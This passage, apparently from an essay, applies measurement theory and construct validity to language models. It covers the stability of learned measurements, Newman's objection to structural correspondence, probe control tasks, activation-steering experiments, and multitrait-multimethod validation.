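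Models of instruments range from detailed analyses of the mechanism to what Tal calls black-box models, which only relate inputs to outputs. Most calibration of text models is of the black-box kind. For example, a probe for latitude fits activations to known latitudes without explaining how the network produced those activations. Even if the fit is excellent, it is hard to predict which new conditions would make the probe inaccurate without such an explanation. By contrast, anyone who understands how a thermometer works knows that direct sunlight can distort its reading.

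According to the Encyclopedia, defenders of this approach require outcomes to be consistent across instruments, environments and models, and also require the assumptions behind those outcomes to fit background theory about the quantity. Consistency is meant to show that the outcome reflects the object rather than the instrument, while the fit with theory is meant to show that it is the intended quantity. Temperature measurement eventually met both requirements. There is less theory about worry or novelty, so measuring them has to rely more on agreement than measurement in physics did.

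Tal doubts that repeated correction will work for well-being questionnaires as it did for thermometers. He asks whether, if several questionnaires correlate well, we should define well-being as whatever they have in common. He cites Anna Alexandrova's argument that ethical considerations also bear on whether such a measure is valid, and Leah McClimans's argument that a good question may have to stay open to interpretation, so uniform answers aren't always the goal.

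### Measurement stability

In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Indrė Žliobaitė (2026) states the agreement requirement as a formal condition on trained models. Engineers design a thermometer around a known physical effect, but a trained model gets its rule from data, and many rules may fit the data about equally well.

Let z be the quantity of interest and C_z the set of contexts in which z keeps its meaning, such as different seasons or cities. A *learned measurement function* is a mapping

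m_θ : X × C_z → ℝ

that takes an input from X and a context and returns a number, which people then interpret as a measurement of z. The subscript θ stands for the parameters that training has set.

An *admissible realisation* is any version of the model that follows the stated training procedure and differs only in ways that predictive testing leaves open. Retraining on new data is an example. So is changing the random starting numbers, which can be enough to alter the themes that a topic model finds in a set of documents. Write M_z for all the measurement functions that the admissible realisations produce. The measurement of z is *stable* if, for every m₁ and m₂ in M_z, every observation o and every context c in C_z,

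m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c).

Here φ₁ and φ₂ convert the observation into the inputs each model uses, so one model may receive a letter as word counts and another as an embedding. The sign ≈ means that the two results are equivalent under the admissible transformations of the scale. Which measurements count as stable depends on the list of admissible realisations, much as Regnault's test depended on what he chose to vary. Almost any measurement is stable when the list is very short, but fewer are as the list grows, until almost none is.

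Žliobaitė argues that three standard tests of a model don't guarantee stability:

- *Generalisation* concerns a model's expected error on new data. Two models can have the same error and make different mistakes.
- *Calibration*, in the machine-learning sense, compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Two models can each know their own error rate and still disagree about a particular case.
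- *Robustness* keeps one model fixed and varies its inputs or surroundings. Stability keeps the quantity fixed and varies the model.

A small example shows how all three can fail to help. Model A reads one degree too high in humid air and one degree too low in dry air, and model B does the reverse. If humid and dry days are equally common at every temperature, both models have the same average error. A stated margin of one degree is equally correct for both, and small disturbances to their inputs may have equally little effect on them. But for a humid day at 20 °C and a dry day at 21 °C, model A gives 21 and 20, while model B gives 19 and 22, so they disagree about which day was warmer, and no change of scale can make them agree.

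Žliobaitė's conclusion that stability is "orthogonal" to the standard criteria is slightly too strong, because low error does secure agreement between models where someone has checked it against true values. The root mean square difference between two models can't exceed the sum of their root mean square errors. If both models are accurate to a hundredth of a degree on some set of cases, they agree to within two hundredths on those cases. Her argument is strongest where errors are large, where conditions have changed since the check, or where there are no true values, as with worry.

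She acknowledges that agreement does not imply measurement either. Two models that return 15 °C for every input agree perfectly, but neither measures anything.

### The air-quality experiment

To show the problem in real data, Žliobaitė used the UCI Air Quality dataset, which contains time-stamped readings from chemical sensors along with humidity and temperature. She trained two linear models to infer the temperature. Each received absolute humidity, relative humidity and the output of two chemical sensors:

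| | Shared inputs | Sensors used by this model only |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Absolute and relative humidity | Those aimed at carbon monoxide and at nitrogen oxides |
| Model B | Absolute and relative humidity | Those aimed at non-methane hydrocarbons and at nitrogen dioxide |

Her code sorts the records by time, trains on the first 60%, skips the next 20% and tests on the last 20%. The gap makes it more likely that the sensors' relation to temperature has changed by the test period. The code also drops any record with a missing value in any column, even one that neither model uses, so if a pollutant went unrecorded for months, the experiment would lose all the data from those months.

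The two models had comparable mean squared errors in training and in the test period. Their confidence intervals covered the true temperature about equally often, and their errors grew in a similar way as she added noise to the inputs. By the usual standards, the models were interchangeable. But when she plotted the difference between their predictions against the true temperature, its size and direction varied systematically. She takes this as a violation of stability. In her framework, it shows that the measurement itself isn't well defined, not that one model is right and the other wrong.

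### How much disagreement would survive recalibration

A difference that varies with temperature is weaker evidence than it looks, for the two reasons explained below. This analysis is not in Žliobaitė's paper, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

One reason is that least-squares models pull their predictions toward the mean. A model with imperfect information does best, on average, by guessing cautiously, so it predicts too low on hot days and too high on cold ones. On the training data the amount of shrinkage has an exact value. If one fits a straight line to the predictions as a function of the true temperature, its slope is R², the share of the variation in temperature that the model accounts for. Suppose that the mean is 15 °C and that R² is 0.9 for model A and 0.8 for model B. Along the fitted lines,

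| True temperature (°C) | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 25 | 24 | 23 | +1 |

The difference rises steadily with temperature, although the models here differ only in how much information they have. This can't be the whole explanation if their errors are very similar, because two models with equal mean squared errors on the training data also have equal R², and the trend disappears. After the sensors' behaviour has shifted, equal errors no longer imply equal R². One model's predictions may then shrink more and scatter less than the other's, with the same total error.

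The other reason is that the definition requires agreement only up to an admissible transformation, which for °C is any change of the form ax + b. The readings of a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer differ by 32 in freezing water and by 112 in boiling water. The difference depends on the state being measured, but both thermometers measure the same thing.

Straight-line recalibration undoes the shrinkage in the example and removes the whole trend. Subtracting 15 from each prediction, dividing by 0.9 for model A or 0.8 for model B, and adding 15 back turns 24 and 23 both into 25. Recalibration leaves the scatter around the line, any curve in the relation, and any dependence on other conditions, such as the humid and dry days above. The scatter grows a little, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies it. Model A's mean squared error rises from 10% to about 11% of the variance in temperature,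 and model B's from 20% to 25%.

Žliobaitė's comparison does not show how much of the models' disagreement in the air-quality data would remain after recalibration. One could test this by fitting the recalibration on the first half of the test period and applying it to the second. If the models then agreed apart from random scatter, they would be like two noisy thermometers with different scales. If a conversion that worked in one month failed in the next, the instability would be real, because a legitimate change of scale has to hold in every context.

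She could fairly reply that both models are supposed to report degrees Celsius, and that a user who replaces one with the other gets different numbers without warning. That is a good reason to test for disagreement before swapping models, but it doesn't show that the temperature measurement is ill-defined.

Physics provides a further check. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, and that maximum depends almost entirely on temperature. Dividing absolute by relative humidity therefore gives a number that determines the temperature, using only the two inputs that the models share. A linear model can't divide one input by another, so it compensates with whatever useful information the chemical sensors' readings happen to contain. Someone who modelled the instrument in Tal's way would probably have noticed this and had little need for those sensors.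 There is no such formula for working out how much worry a letter expresses.

### Readings that predict what happens next

Two thermometers stuck at the same reading agree perfectly, so one might require more of a measurement than agreement. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposes two requirements in *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*. The output should be simple and have a clear meaning, as a single number does. It should also reproducibly predict other events across a broad range of contexts. For example, if a thermometer shows that X is hotter than Y, we can predict that X will cool and Y will warm when they touch, other things being equal.

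This prediction requires only order, so it could be made equally well with a thermometer that displayed the square of the kelvin temperature. Predicting the temperature X and Y will end up at also requires the spacing. The METR staff member's post uses the simplicity of relations to narrow the choice of scale. Absolute temperature raised to the power 2.7 is related to all the same phenomena as temperature, but less simply.

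Wentworth was thinking of interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. He often heard proposals to have people examine parts of networks and write explanations, then train another network to produce such explanations. He compares this to having people stick their fingers in things and report how hot they feel, then training a network to copy the reports. That network would be far less useful to science than a thermometer, because reports in ordinary language are ambiguous and copying them skips the step that made thermometers valuable, which was noticing that one number per object predicts which way heat will flow. One commenter adds that there would be no reason to trust such a network at temperatures beyond the range people can feel, such as those in a pottery kiln.

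Another commenter replies that it depends on what one wants to measure. Fingers are probably a good instrument for measuring how hot something feels to people, and human reports may be the most valid measure of things that exist only in someone's head. Such reports can be reliable and fairly precise, and they may predict dependably, though less strictly than a thermometer does. A third commenter objects that nobody knows quite what human reports measure or how they would extend to unfamiliar cases, and that a network trained to imitate them adds another source of error.

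The second commenter's distinction seems right, and it applies to the example of the worried letter. If the construct is how worried a letter sounds, readers' reports are the natural standard, and a model that reproduces them on new letters is measuring what it should. If the construct is how worried the author was, readers are instruments too, working from the same text as the model, and a model that imitates them will also copy their mistakes. Wentworth's requirement then suggests looking for something the author's worry should affect, such as whether the author writes again or attends the public hearing.

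Even then, one number may not be enough. The METR staff member points out that one AI model may be better at writing Python and another at translating Latin, so their capability ranking depends on the tasks chosen. Similarly, a letter's author may be very worried about losing a job to AI but hardly worried about AI safety, and a single rating of worry would not predict what that person does about each.

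## The view that internal structure tracks the world only if the model uses it

On the third view, an LLM's internal structure tracks the world only if the LLM uses that structure to produce its output. For example, if the distances between an LLM's activations for city names match the distances between the cities, the match counts as tracking geography only if the LLM relies on it. A researcher can check whether an LLM's readings preserve the order of known states, or agree with another model's readings, without knowing how the LLM uses its activations. The third view comes from the philosophy of mind, where it is a response to an old objection that matching structures are too easy to find.

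### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. For example, we can infer that the causes of the notes we hear form a series, as the pitches do, but not what those causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied that if Russell were right, we would know almost nothing about that world.

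For Newman, two systems have the same structure if a relation-preserving mapping, like the one from cups of water to numbers, pairs their members one to one. His example is a random group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though a line on paper is nothing like an acquaintance.

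One can apply his argument to a text model using four cities, listed from north to south (Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo), and four different vectors. The vectors can come from anywhere, even a random number generator.

1. Pair each vector with a city in any way you like.
2. List every pair of cities in which the first is further north than the second. There are six.
3. Replace each city on the list with its vector.
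4. Define a relation V that holds between two vectors exactly when that pair is on the new list.

V now has the same structure among the vectors as "further north than" has among the cities. The recipe used only one fact about the vectors, that there were four of them. Newman concluded that if we say only that some relation with a given structure exists among a collection of things, we convey nothing about them except how many there are. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, argue that on Russell's view only questions of number would be left for science to discover.

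Newman anticipated the objection that V is just a list and not a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, but he showed that real relations are nearly as easy to find. Suppose four things are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that holds between the first and each of the others, but between no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is real, though trivial. We would have to exclude trivial relations and keep important ones, and Newman saw no way to do this when all we know about a relation is which things it connects.

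He objected to the claim that *some* relation has the right structure, but accepted that claims about a definite relation can be important. If a researcher specifies in advance that straight-line distance between activations should follow distance between cities, the claim isn't trivial, because it can be false.

The objection returns when the researcher chooses the relation after seeing the data, as happens in training a probe. Suppose that the activation vectors h₁, …, hₙ for n cities are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any numbers y₁, …, yₙ whatever, there are weights w such that

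w · hᵢ = yᵢ for every city i.

With 1,000 cities and 4,096 activations for each, a probe can typically reproduce the true latitudes exactly, but it can do the same with random latitudes. Only the test on new cities can show whether the probe was fitted to true or random latitudes.

### The reply that the system must exploit the structure

Many philosophers explain mental representation partly by a match between structures in the brain and structures in the world, so they need an answer to Newman. One answer is that a structural correspondence makes something a representation only if a system uses, or exploits, it to accomplish some task. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) counts Chris Swoyer, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and Nicholas Shea among those who have defended versions of this answer.

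*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the standard example, the rat's hippocampus. It contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular familiar location. Cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections among the cells mirrors the layout of the places. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network without input from its current surroundings, and so find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat gets to its food efficiently because the connections match the layout. An arbitrary relation like V would not help the rat do this.

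Artiga sets out a test for exploitation that earlier writers had suggested. If strengthening the correspondence makes the system more likely to succeed at its task, and weakening it makes success less likely, we have some evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. He applies the test to a simplified cricket with a cell that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off. If an injection changed this to 100 times, but the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape bats as often as before. The cricket therefore uses the cell's two states but not the ratio between their firing rates.

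Much the same is true of a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate depends on brightness. We could explain its contribution with a list that matches each firing rate to a brightness and an effect on later processing. The rates could be assigned to brightness levels in any order, as long as every entry stayed correct.

These examples matter to Artiga because "exploited" can mean several things. On a loose reading, a correspondence is exploited if it helps explain why each internal state occurs in the right circumstances. Simple detectors, and perhaps even thermostats, would then qualify. On a stricter reading, the system must use relations among its states, and Shea also requires some component to respond to those relations. Artiga doubts that any of these readings picks out the special class of representations that the view's defenders want. The stricter readings are the relevant ones for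 text models, since the question is whether the model uses the distances and directions among its activations.

### Can a system that has only text exploit the structure of the world?

Many LLMs take in and produce only text, so they seem to have no dealings with cities or colours. Williams recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

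Some writers answer that the octopus could pick up the structure of the world from the structure of the messages. Williams agrees this is possible but thinks finding a correspondence inside an LLM doesn't establish it. He divides the question of whether the model exploits the correspondence into two parts.

*Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the internal relation. Williams illustrates this with an example from Shea. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and one could pair a person's neurons with things in the environment so that the colour differences mirrored some relation among those things. But nothing in the brain responds to the colour difference between two neurons, so the brain can't exploit this correspondence.

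*Success relevance* means that the system's performance depends on how well the internal relation matches the outside one. By chance, distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its own activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

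### Sending countries to their capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, offer some evidence on causal sensitivity. They mainly studied GPT2-Medium, a small LLM with 24 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time. Both parts add a vector to the running activations. Researchers can therefore take the activations at any layer, apply the step that normally turns the last activations into probabilities, and see which token has the highest probability.

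When the prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland, "Poland" ranked first at layer 18 and "Warsaw" ranked first at layer 19. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector, o, that the feedforward part of layer 19 had added. If adding o moves the activations from Poland to Warsaw, it may also move them from other countries to their capitals.

To find out, they gave the model nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". This text leads the model to expect "China" next but contains no hint that capitals matter. They then replaced the feedforward outputs in the last five or six layers with o, and "Beijing" moved into the lead. They repeated the experiment with 248 countries and territories, and used similar vectors to capitalise words and to put verbs in the past tense:

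| Task | Correct token came first | Intervention had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | About 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the right answer moved up without reaching the top. The average position of the capital, calculated from reciprocal ranks, rose from about 10th to about 3rd.

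When the intervention on capitals failed, the country's name usually remained the model's top prediction, though a random city sometimes replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that its training text seldom mentioned. In GPT-J, a larger model, the upper-case vector worked well but the effect on capitals was weak. The characteristic pattern, in which the country is the top prediction first and the answer then replaces it, was also missing for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as that between a country and its official language.

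One vector can serve many countries only if the step from country to capital is roughly the same for each, so the results are evidence that a relation among activations affects the output. Williams speculates further that the model might compute the step from France to Paris in the prompt and then apply it to Poland, in which case it would be responding directly to a relation between two of its own states. The experiment doesn't show this, because the model might instead add one stored "capital of" vector whenever the prompt calls for a capital, without comparing France with Paris. Williams also stresses that one has to establish sensitivity case by case, because a model that responds to this step may not respond to distances among activations in general.

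### Does the model mirror the world or the words?

Even if a model's processing responds to an internal relation that matches the world, that match may not explain the model's success. Word usage also has a structure, which partly mirrors the world. For example, people mention Warsaw in connection with Poland because Warsaw is its capital. An LLM might exploit a match between its activations and these patterns of usage, and the match with actual countries and capitals would then be a side effect. The same could be true of the correspondences researchers have found for colour, space and time.

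Williams imagines a case in which naming a capital and predicting the next word require different answers. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it, and most still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody has retrained the LLM, so it answers "Warsaw" too. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict the most likely next word. We can't tell from this case which structure the LLM exploits, because it answers "Warsaw" either way. But the case does show that we need to know what counts as success before we can say whether a correspondence contributes to it.

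For this, Williams turns to training history, following Shea's account of animals. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because these things were usually nutritious, so a frog that swallows a pellet has failed. Similarly, an LLM's task depends on what shaped its behaviour:

- In *pre-training*, the LLM learns to predict the next token in existing text. If the likeliest continuation is false, nothing in this process discourages it. Williams concludes that an LLM with only this training has the task of producing probable text.
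- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then guide further training of the LLM. The raters may prefer answers that are helpful and honest. Here, Williams argues, answers can win because they are true, so giving true answers can become part of the LLM's task.

The second argument needs a qualification, because human feedback rewards what raters approve of and so favours truth only as far as they know it or check it. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will approve of "Warsaw". Feedback still differs from pre-training in that a rater can look up an answer, whereas pre-training only compares the LLM's predictions with existing text.

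Knowing an LLM's task doesn't settle which structure it exploits. Even an LLM whose task is to produce probable text might rely on the actual capitals as an intermediate step. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the right answer and adjust away from it. Williams proposes testing which structure an LLM exploits with cases where usage and fact diverge. Australia is probably one, since people may mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. The experimenter would adjust the activations at some layer to match the real capitals more closely, then separately to match the patterns of usage more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Performance would be measured by the probability of the output for a purely pre-trained LLM, and by its truth for an LLM trained to give true answers.

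### What a probe can supply by itself

Much of the evidence for structure inside LLMs comes from probes, but a probe can recover a quantity that the LLM never uses. Worse, the probe may have learned the quantity from its own training data while relying little on the LLM.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect the second problem. They studied probes that use activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They paired this task with a *control task*, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that the word keeps wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word gets which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control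 task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracies in the first column, but they are not equally informative. The larger network learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network reduces the memorising and barely lowers its accuracy.

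Accounting for selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the task doesn't resemble language and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well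 as on the probe, so it doesn't measure only what the probe contributes.

Probes for latitude need a different control. Because their test cities are new, memorising cities won't help, but memorising countries might. Suppose an LLM's activations indicate which country a city is in and nothing else about its position. A probe could learn from the training cities that Norway is far north and Egypt much further south, and then place new Norwegian and Egyptian cities fairly well, using latitudes that came from the researcher's data. A researcher could check for this by shuffling the latitudes among countries, moving each country's cities as a group, and training the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well as before, the LLM may be supplying only the countries.

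Even a probe that passes every such control may be detecting something the LLM never uses. Finding out requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### Changing what the probe reads

Williams discusses an experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues (2023). They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from values that the probes would read as its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models markedly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

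This comes close to the test for exploitation, since it weakens and strengthens a correspondence and measures the effect on success. Williams has two reservations. Both models had only been trained to predict text, so on his account the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable rather than less accurate. They also varied only the match with real geography. Unless they also vary the match with word usage, they can't tell which of the two the models exploit.

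A more recent experiment suggests another reason for caution. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the LLM Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Linear probes identified the list's mean, one of nine possible values from 300 to 700, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last.

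Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the mean of the output by changing the activations. They took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved them in a straight line towards the average activations for a mean of 700. When the mean of the output reached 500, its spread had become far too large. The activations for intermediate means lie along a curve, which the straight line did not follow. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed much closer to 100.

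The output followed the activations along the curve, which is good evidence of causal sensitivity, though Sarfati and colleagues didn't trace which parts of the network were responsible. Their result also complicates experiments like the one on cities. If pushing activations along a probe's direction makes an LLM worse at geography, the model may have been using latitude, or the push may have moved the activations where they never normally go, which could damage almost any ability. Comparing that push with equally large ones in unrelated directions would help distinguish these explanations.

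Williams concludes that having only text doesn't in principle prevent an LLM from exploiting correspondences with the world, but it is an open empirical question which LLMs do so, and for which parts of the world.

### Who has to use the structure?

A thermometer measures temperature without using its own reading. The mercury expands, and a person looks at it and decides whether to wear a coat. If we connect the thermometer to a switch that controls the heating, the combined device uses the reading, but the thermometer measures the temperature no better than before. This suggests that the third view, at least as an account of measurement, is wrong to require the instrument to use its internal structure, because only the person who takes the reading has to use it.

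Artiga's examples support this, although he is writing about representation. When someone travels from Paris to Berlin with a map, the traveller exploits the match between distances on paper and distances on the ground. An experimenter who records the firing rates of an animal's light-sensitive cell can use their order to work out which of two lights was brighter, even if the animal's brain makes no use of that order. Similarly, a researcher could measure latitude with activations that an LLM does not use.

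Defenders of the third view can reply that moving the condition to the user revives Newman's objection, because a user with a flexible enough probe can find any structure. But the user can guard against this without requiring the LLM to use the structure, by choosing the relation in advance, testing it on new cases and running a control to find out what the probe contributes.

Use does matter when the LLM itself is being measured. Whether an LLM treats a statement as false when it composes an answer is a question about a state that affects the answer. A probe that perfectly separates true from false statements would still measure the wrong thing if the LLM's answers didn't depend on what the probe reads. Measuring a structure the LLM uses may also have a practical advantage, because further training is likely to preserve a structure that performance depends on, whereas a by-product could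 disappear without lowering performance, and the user might not notice.

Williams's rival hypothesis also remains a problem for someone who only wants to learn about the world. If a reading follows usage rather than fact, it will be right about Poland today but may be wrong about Australia, whether or not the LLM uses the structure behind the reading.

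## The view that a score must be validated against rival explanations

A probe that seems to recover latitude from an LLM may only be detecting how people write about cities. Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests in the 1950s. A questionnaire score might reflect anxiety, ambition or a habit of ticking "yes", and nobody had a standard sample of anxiety to check it against. On the fourth view, a score measures a construct only if it has survived tests against such rival explanations. Most of these tests don't require looking inside the instrument, so they apply to an LLM's written ratings as well as to embeddings.

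### A network of expected relations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss constructs that have no adequate criterion. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a skewed desk blotter. That rating may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test score it is used to check.

They proposed writing down the laws in which the construct occurs, and called this set of laws a *nomological network*. Some laws connect the construct to other constructs, and others to things people can observe. Together, the laws predict which correlations the test scores should show.

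Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

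Sometimes we can put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

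The network can also lead researchers to replace the standard they started from, much as in Chang's epistemic iteration. The mercury thermometer first had to agree roughly with people's sense of touch, but its readings fitted better than touch did with melting points and later with the theory of molecular motion, so touch stopped being the criterion. An LLM's ratings of worry could in principle replace readers' judgements, but only if the ratings fitted better with other facts about worry.

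On this account, a researcher should therefore predict, before scoring any letters, which traits and behaviors worry will correlate with and which it won't. For instance, worried writers might be more likely to attend a public hearing, but their worry should be only weakly related to how well they spell.

### Agreement and distinctness

According to Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the network idea was useful in theory but came without a method that researchers could apply. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, supplied one. *Convergent validation* checks that independent ways of measuring the same trait agree. *Discriminant validation* checks that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. Every score depends on both the trait and the method, so a researcher needs at least two traits and two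 methods to separate them. The researcher measures each trait by each method, correlates everything with everything, and looks for four things:

1. Two measures of one trait by different methods correlate substantially.
2. They correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits show a similar pattern of correlations whichever methods one uses.

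Suppose an LLM and a panel of readers each rate letters for worry and anger. If the LLM's worry ratings correlate 0.5 with the readers' worry ratings but 0.7 with its own anger ratings, they fail the third check. The LLM may be rating how negative a letter sounds in general.

Real tests often did much worse. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. In the classic failure of discriminant validation, R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a social intelligence test, social intelligence did not emerge as a separate trait. Three of the test's subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of ordinary mental ability.

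Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two prompts to the same LLM is near the reliability end, so a researcher who wants evidence of validity needs a second method that works differently.

### The construct as a cause

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, based on causes instead of correlations. It calls a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, equates validity with the truth of the claim that the scores measure the attribute. Whether that claim is true depends on what "measures" means, and one theory the paper examines to answer this is fundamental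 measurement theory, the tradition behind the first view.

For a letter, the causal account requires a chain from the author's worry through the text to the score. If the author had been more worried, all else being equal, the letter would have been different and the LLM would have given it a higher score. Few people would deny that worry exists, but it is less clear that the novelty of a scientific paper is the kind of thing that can cause a score.

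The existence condition is harder to meet when the LLM is what is being measured. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, and therefore prefers the network account. This doubt doesn't apply to measuring worry in letters, because the worry is a person's.

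The causal account rules out coincidental correlations, but it allows the cause to operate in any way. If an LLM's ratings depend only on the length of a letter, and worry makes people write longer letters, then worry causes variation in the ratings and the LLM meets both conditions. A thermometer in the sun also meets them, because warmer air still raises its reading even though sunlight does too. Someone who accepts this account must still find out how much of a score comes from other causes.

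### Which direction is the construct?

Li and colleagues apply this tradition to embeddings. They use the term *proxy presumption* for computing a convenient geometric quantity, usually a cosine distance, and calling it "novelty" or "bias" without enough evidence that it measures either.

Their first argument concerns models that learn from unlabeled text. They suppose that each document results from a construct value c, such as worry, and nuisance values z, such as topic and length. They assume that these factors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This makes the prior, the assumed distribution of the factors, rotationally symmetric. With two factors, for example, a scatter plot of many documents is a round cloud that looks the same however one turns it.

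Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates

u = (c + z)/√2 and v = (z − c)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and normal with variance 1. A model that works with u and v, and turns them back into c and z before generating text, gives every document the same probability as a model that works with c and z directly. Training that depends only on the probability of the documents can't favour one model over the other. A researcher who takes the first coordinate to be worry might therefore be reading an equal mixture of worry and topic.

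The argument depends on the symmetry. If worry had a skewed distribution, the cloud wouldn't be round, and turning it would generally change its shape. But skew alone isn't enough to recover c without labels. If the factors can produce text in any way, one can reshape each independent, continuous factor into a normal one, rotate, and reshape back, which again mixes the factors without changing the documents. One also has to restrict how the factors combine, for example by assuming that they add up. Many embedding models learn by methods other than maximising the probability of documents, so for them the proposition is a warning rather than a proof.

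Labels make it possible to find the direction of worry, because the rotation preserves all the information. Worry is still present as c = (u − v)/√2, and a regression on letters with known worry can find that direction. Interventions can also find it. If someone rewrites a letter to sound more worried and changes nothing else, the difference between the two embeddings points in the direction of worry. Both methods can fail. For example, if all the worried letters in the labelled set are about AI and all the calm ones are about parking, the regression may find the direction for AI instead.

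### Opposite attitudes with a similarity of 0.8

Rotating an embedding preserves angles, so rotation can't explain what is wrong with using cosine similarity to measure a construct, although rescaling the axes would change the similarity. Li and colleagues give a second argument against cosine similarity, which holds even if the embedding keeps the construct and the nuisance factors in separate coordinates. Cosine similarity uses all the coordinates, so a large nuisance component can outweigh the construct.

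Take two letters about the same topic with opposite attitudes to it. Give them construct values of 1 and −1 and a shared topic value of 3, so that their vectors are (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Their cosine similarity is

[(1)(−1) + (3)(3)] / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8.

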